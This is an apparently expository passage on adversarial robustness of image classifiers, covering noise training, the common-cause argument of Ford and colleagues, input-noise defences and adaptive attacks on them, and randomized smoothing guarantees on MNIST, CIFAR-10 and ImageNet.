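The strongest noise lowered accuracy by nine points and did not change the share of vulnerable images. Drawing the noise from a ball instead of a cube gave much the same results. The clearest improvement was in the network that separates ships from trucks, where the share of vulnerable images fell from 78.0% to 61.9%, but accuracy also fell from 95.8% to 74.6%.

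Training with the weakest noise made the networks easier to attack than ordinary training did, and successful attacks became longer only as the training noise grew. The paper warns that this increase may be misleading. A less accurate network already misclassifies images near its decision boundary, so the shortest attacks are left out of the average.

Two features of the experiment bias the results against noise training. The networks saw only noisy images during training, which may explain part of their loss of accuracy on clean ones. The main measure also counts an image as vulnerable whether changing its classification takes a perturbation of 0.5 or 4.9, so it would hardly reflect a moderate increase in the perturbation needed.

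### The case for a common cause

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors under noise and nearby crafted perturbations are two signs of one weakness. Let μ be the share of noisy copies of an image that a classifier gets wrong. Turning round the earlier formula for a flat boundary gives the distance to the nearest error,

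$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses the function Φ used earlier. An error rate of 1% under noise of σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error at 0.23. The same noise has a length of 2.8 on an MNIST digit and 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 photograph. The crafted perturbation is then much shorter than the noise, but no shorter than the noise errors would lead one to expect.

This suggests a better noise test than waiting for a label change that never happens. The tester raises the noise until 1% of the draws change the image's predicted label, then multiplies that σ by 2.33 to estimate the boundary distance. Ford and colleagues compared this estimate with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The estimate was close for most images, both for networks with ordinary training and for networks trained on noise. It was least accurate for the adversarially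 trained CIFAR-10 network, whose errors were further away than predicted.

For single images, the distance to an error can still differ a good deal from the formula's prediction. For one CIFAR-10 image, the predicted distance to a particular kind of error was 0.081, but the attack found one at 0.159. (The paper gives the share of noisy copies with this error as 0.21%, but a distance of 0.081 corresponds to 2.1%.) For a photograph of a panda, the predicted distance was 0.246, and the attack found an error at 0.189. An attack that could choose any wrong label found one at only 0.024.

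Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which doesn't assume a flat boundary. If a classifier gets a share $\mu < 1/2$ of an image's noisy copies wrong, at least half of the copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. For a given error rate, errors are farthest from the typical noisy copy when the boundary is flat. The theorem doesn't limit the distance from the original image to an error, which may be greater than the distance from its copies.

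If the two kinds of error have the same cause, a method that reduces one should reduce the other. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved accuracy under noise, and noise training moderately improved resistance to attacks. The nine-pair experiment gave a different result, perhaps partly because of the training procedure. Ford and colleagues drew a new noise level for each image, from zero up to a maximum, so their networks also trained on nearly clean images. On ImageNet, noise training up to σ = 0.4 lowered accuracy on clean images only from 75.9% to 74.2%. Ford and colleagues also measured distances with a stronger attack instead of counting the images that any perturbation up to 5 could flip.

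They propose measuring accuracy under noise to check claimed defences. Six kinds of published ImageNet defence, including JPEG compression and random resizing, had seemed to work because they made gradients useless to an attacker, but none of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. The check is useful because, as far as they knew in 2019, a third party had confirmed the robustness figures of only one defence, adversarial training with PGD, although researchers had published hundreds of defence papers.

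### The exception on MNIST

The MNIST version of that one confirmed defence fails the check. Ford and colleagues compared it with an ordinary network under several kinds of random change:

| Network | Unaltered digits | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | Random warping | Noise in 100 digit-like directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 96.9% | 89.5% | 63.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 98.4% | 78.2% | 93.2% | 47.1% |

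Under Gaussian noise, the adversarially trained network makes seven times as many errors as the ordinary one. Ford and colleagues give the same explanation already mentioned for its errors on strokes: the network learns to apply a threshold to each pixel, which breaks the assumption that the classifier is nearly linear. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, halfway between blank and solid ink. An attack that can change each pixel by at most 0.3 cannot move a blank pixel past the threshold. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 exceeds 0.5 in 4.8% of draws, so about 30 of some 600 blank pixels cross the threshold and become specks of solid ink.

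This network can be stable around clean digits and still obey the isoperimetric inequality, because the inequality implies that errors lie near the noisy copies. If noise of 0.3 makes the network misread a digit 21.8% of the time, half of that digit's noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error. On MNIST, protection against small changes to every pixel reduced noise tolerance, whereas a common cause would predict that the two improve together. Ford and colleagues present MNIST as a special case.

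The last column of the table is harder to explain. The researchers drew Gaussian noise and kept only the part that lies in the 100 directions in which MNIST digits vary most. If they did nothing else to it, the remaining noise has an L2 size of about 3, compared with 8.4 for the full noise, yet the ordinary network's error rate rose from 3.1% to 36.7%. Near a flat boundary, part of the noise cannot cause more errors than all of it. Either the researchers enlarged the noise after selecting the directions, or the boundary is far from flat along them. In either case, passing a test with independent pixel noise is weak evidence that a network can withstand noise that resembles handwriting.

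### Noise added to incoming images

A defender can also add noise to the attacker's finished image. Dziedzic and Krishnan took a CIFAR-10 network that had 93.56% accuracy and attacked it until it misclassified every image. Adding a suitable amount of random noise before classification restored the accuracy to about 85%. Colour reduction and compression worked about as well, and the amount of distortion mattered more than its kind.

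A flat boundary cannot produce this recovery, because noise would move a crafted image back to the correct side in fewer than half of the draws. The misclassified region around each of these images must therefore be narrow enough for noise to move the image out of it easily.

The protection disappears once the attacker expects it. A larger perturbation moves the image deeper into the wrong region, where adding noise no longer restores the correct classification. The attacker doesn't need to know which noise the defender uses. Dziedzic and Krishnan crafted images to withstand Laplace noise, which has more extreme values than Gaussian noise. With only one step of adaptation, the attack left a network defended with Gaussian noise classifying 23.8% of the images correctly. Without a limit on the number of steps, it reduced the accuracy to zero.

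Noise defences resisted attacks better when the network had also trained with the noise. One example, RobustNet, adds noise before every convolutional layer during training and use. An attacker can reduce the effect of the randomness by averaging the gradient over several draws of the noise. Averaging over ten draws per step lowered RobustNet's accuracy by about ten percentage points more than standard PGD did.

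### Taking a vote

Randomized smoothing goes further and produces a guarantee. It replaces the original classifier $f$ with a new one, $g$, that adds Gaussian noise to an image many times, classifies each copy with $f$ and returns the most frequent answer. Suppose that $f$ answers "4" on noisy copies of an image with probability $p$, greater than one half. Then $g$ answers "4" for every perturbation of that image with an L2 size below

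$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The proof compares two clouds of noise, one around the original image and one around the perturbed image. The region of pixel space where $f$ answers "4" stays where it is, and only the cloud moves. A region that holds a share $p$ of the first cloud loses the most when it is a half-space with its flat face perpendicular to the movement and the cloud moves out of it. For a perturbation of length $\|r\|_2$, the share that remains is then

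$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|r\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is above one half as long as $\|r\|_2$ is below $R$, so "4" keeps its majority. The result holds for any shape of $f$'s boundary. It also holds with clipping, which counts as the first step of $f$.

For example, if noise of σ = 0.3 is added to 1,000 copies of a digit and the classifier labels 960 of them "4", the true probability of that label is at least 94.8%, at 95% confidence. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.948)$ is 1.63, the guaranteed radius is 0.3 × 1.63, or 0.49. A perturbation of length 0.3 could lower the probability of "4" to 73% at worst. At length 0.49, the worst case reaches 50% and the guarantee ends.

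The formula gives the same number as Ford and colleagues' formula, which estimates the distance to $f$'s nearest error by assuming that the boundary is flat. In the smoothing theorem, the number is instead a minimum distance for $g$, whatever the shape of the boundary.

Their noise result for the ordinary MNIST network is enough to calculate a guarantee for its smoothed version. At σ = 0.3 the network misread 3.1% of noisy digits. Digits that it misreads at least half the time can make up at most 6.2% of the test set, or the average would be higher. The vote is therefore right on at least 93.8% of the digits. The same reasoning gives a minimum for each radius:

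| L2 radius | Votes needed for the correct digit | Digits with a guarantee, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 93.8% |
| 0.1 | 63.1% | 91.6% |
| 0.2 | 74.8% | 87.7% |
| 0.3 | 84.1% | 80.5% |
| 0.4 | 90.9% | 66.0% |
| 0.5 | 95.2% | 35.1% |

These minimums are calculated for the least favourable spread of errors over the digits, treating the measured error rate as exact. If a few fragile digits cause most of the errors, the others have larger radii. The guarantees are still modest, since a radius of 0.3 allows a change of 0.3 to one pixel, or of about 0.011 to each of the 784 pixels.

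Gaussian smoothing also cannot match the protection that adversarial training aims for on MNIST, which covers changes of up to 0.3 at every pixel. A change of 0.3 at every pixel has an L2 size of 8.4, and the typical digit is just under 9 from the nearest image of a different digit. Two such images cannot both have a correct guarantee beyond half the distance between them, about 4.5.

The failure of blind noise tests is consistent with the guarantee, because the tests concern $f$ and the guarantee concerns $g$. An attacker who finds the hypothetical layer of wrong answers 0.1 from a digit can fool $f$. But only about one noisy copy in 41,000 falls in that layer, so it has practically no influence on the vote that determines $g$'s answer. Similarly, 2,000 draws without a flip don't establish a minimum distance for $f$, but they give $g$ a radius of 2.97σ, or 0.89 at σ = 0.3.

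### Does smoothing need too many draws?

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* argues against methods that certify or defend a classifier with random noise. The paper concludes from its exponential bound on the flip probability that such methods need exponentially many draws to find even one flip, and therefore exponential computation to detect or prevent attacks reliably.

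For detection in the original classifier, the objection is sound. Smoothing, however, doesn't need to find a flip. The fewer flips there are, the larger the guaranteed radius. If every draw gives the correct answer, the number needed at 95% confidence depends only on the radius in units of σ:

| Guaranteed radius | Draws needed, all with the correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1σ | 18 |
| 2σ | 131 |
| 3σ | 2,218 |
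| 4σ | about 95,000 |
| 5σ | about 10 million |
| 6σ | about 3 billion |

The number of pixels doesn't appear in this calculation, but it matters to the paper's argument because the paper keeps the total length of the noise fixed. With more pixels, σ is smaller, so a given radius is a larger multiple of it. Noise with a length of 2.8 has σ = 0.1 on MNIST but only 0.007 on an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values. A radius of 0.3 is 3σ in the first case and more than 40σ in the second, far beyond what any practical number of draws would reach.

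The defender can instead raise σ in proportion to the radius. The number of draws then stays the same, but the noise gets larger and the classifier has to recognise the image through it. On MNIST, a radius of 1.8 would take about three billion draws with σ = 0.3 and only 2,218 with σ = 0.6, provided that the network classifies every noisy copy correctly. Smoothing therefore usually starts with a network trained on noise. Noise training did little to protect the networks that were attacked directly, but when a network votes over noisy copies, it raises $p$ and therefore the radius.

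It is hard to train a network to be accurate under heavy noise. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise of σ = 0.15 until it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, but it was correct on only 77.5% of noisy test images. In a related measurement on networks trained with noise of σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had a flip probability of at least one in a thousand.

### Withstanding most perturbations

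Probabilistic robustness is a target between average accuracy and complete stability. A digit passes if the classifier is right under at least a stated share of random perturbations, such as 99%. Robey's thesis and the *PRBench* comparison, both from 2025, use measures of this kind. Robey's ordinarily trained MNIST network scored almost perfectly on this measure but had no protection against PGD within the same limit. The two ordinarily trained MNIST networks from 2026 described earlier failed almost as completely under PGD.

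The number of draws also limits what such a score can show about a single digit. If one of Robey's 100 draws flips the answer, the digit still meets the 99% standard, but at 95% confidence its true probability of a correct answer could be as low as 95.3%. Establishing 99% for one digit at that confidence takes about 300 draws without a flip. If the noise were Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a digit truly met the standard, a majority vote over noisy copies of it would be guaranteed to stay correct under any perturbation with an L2 norm below 2.33σ.
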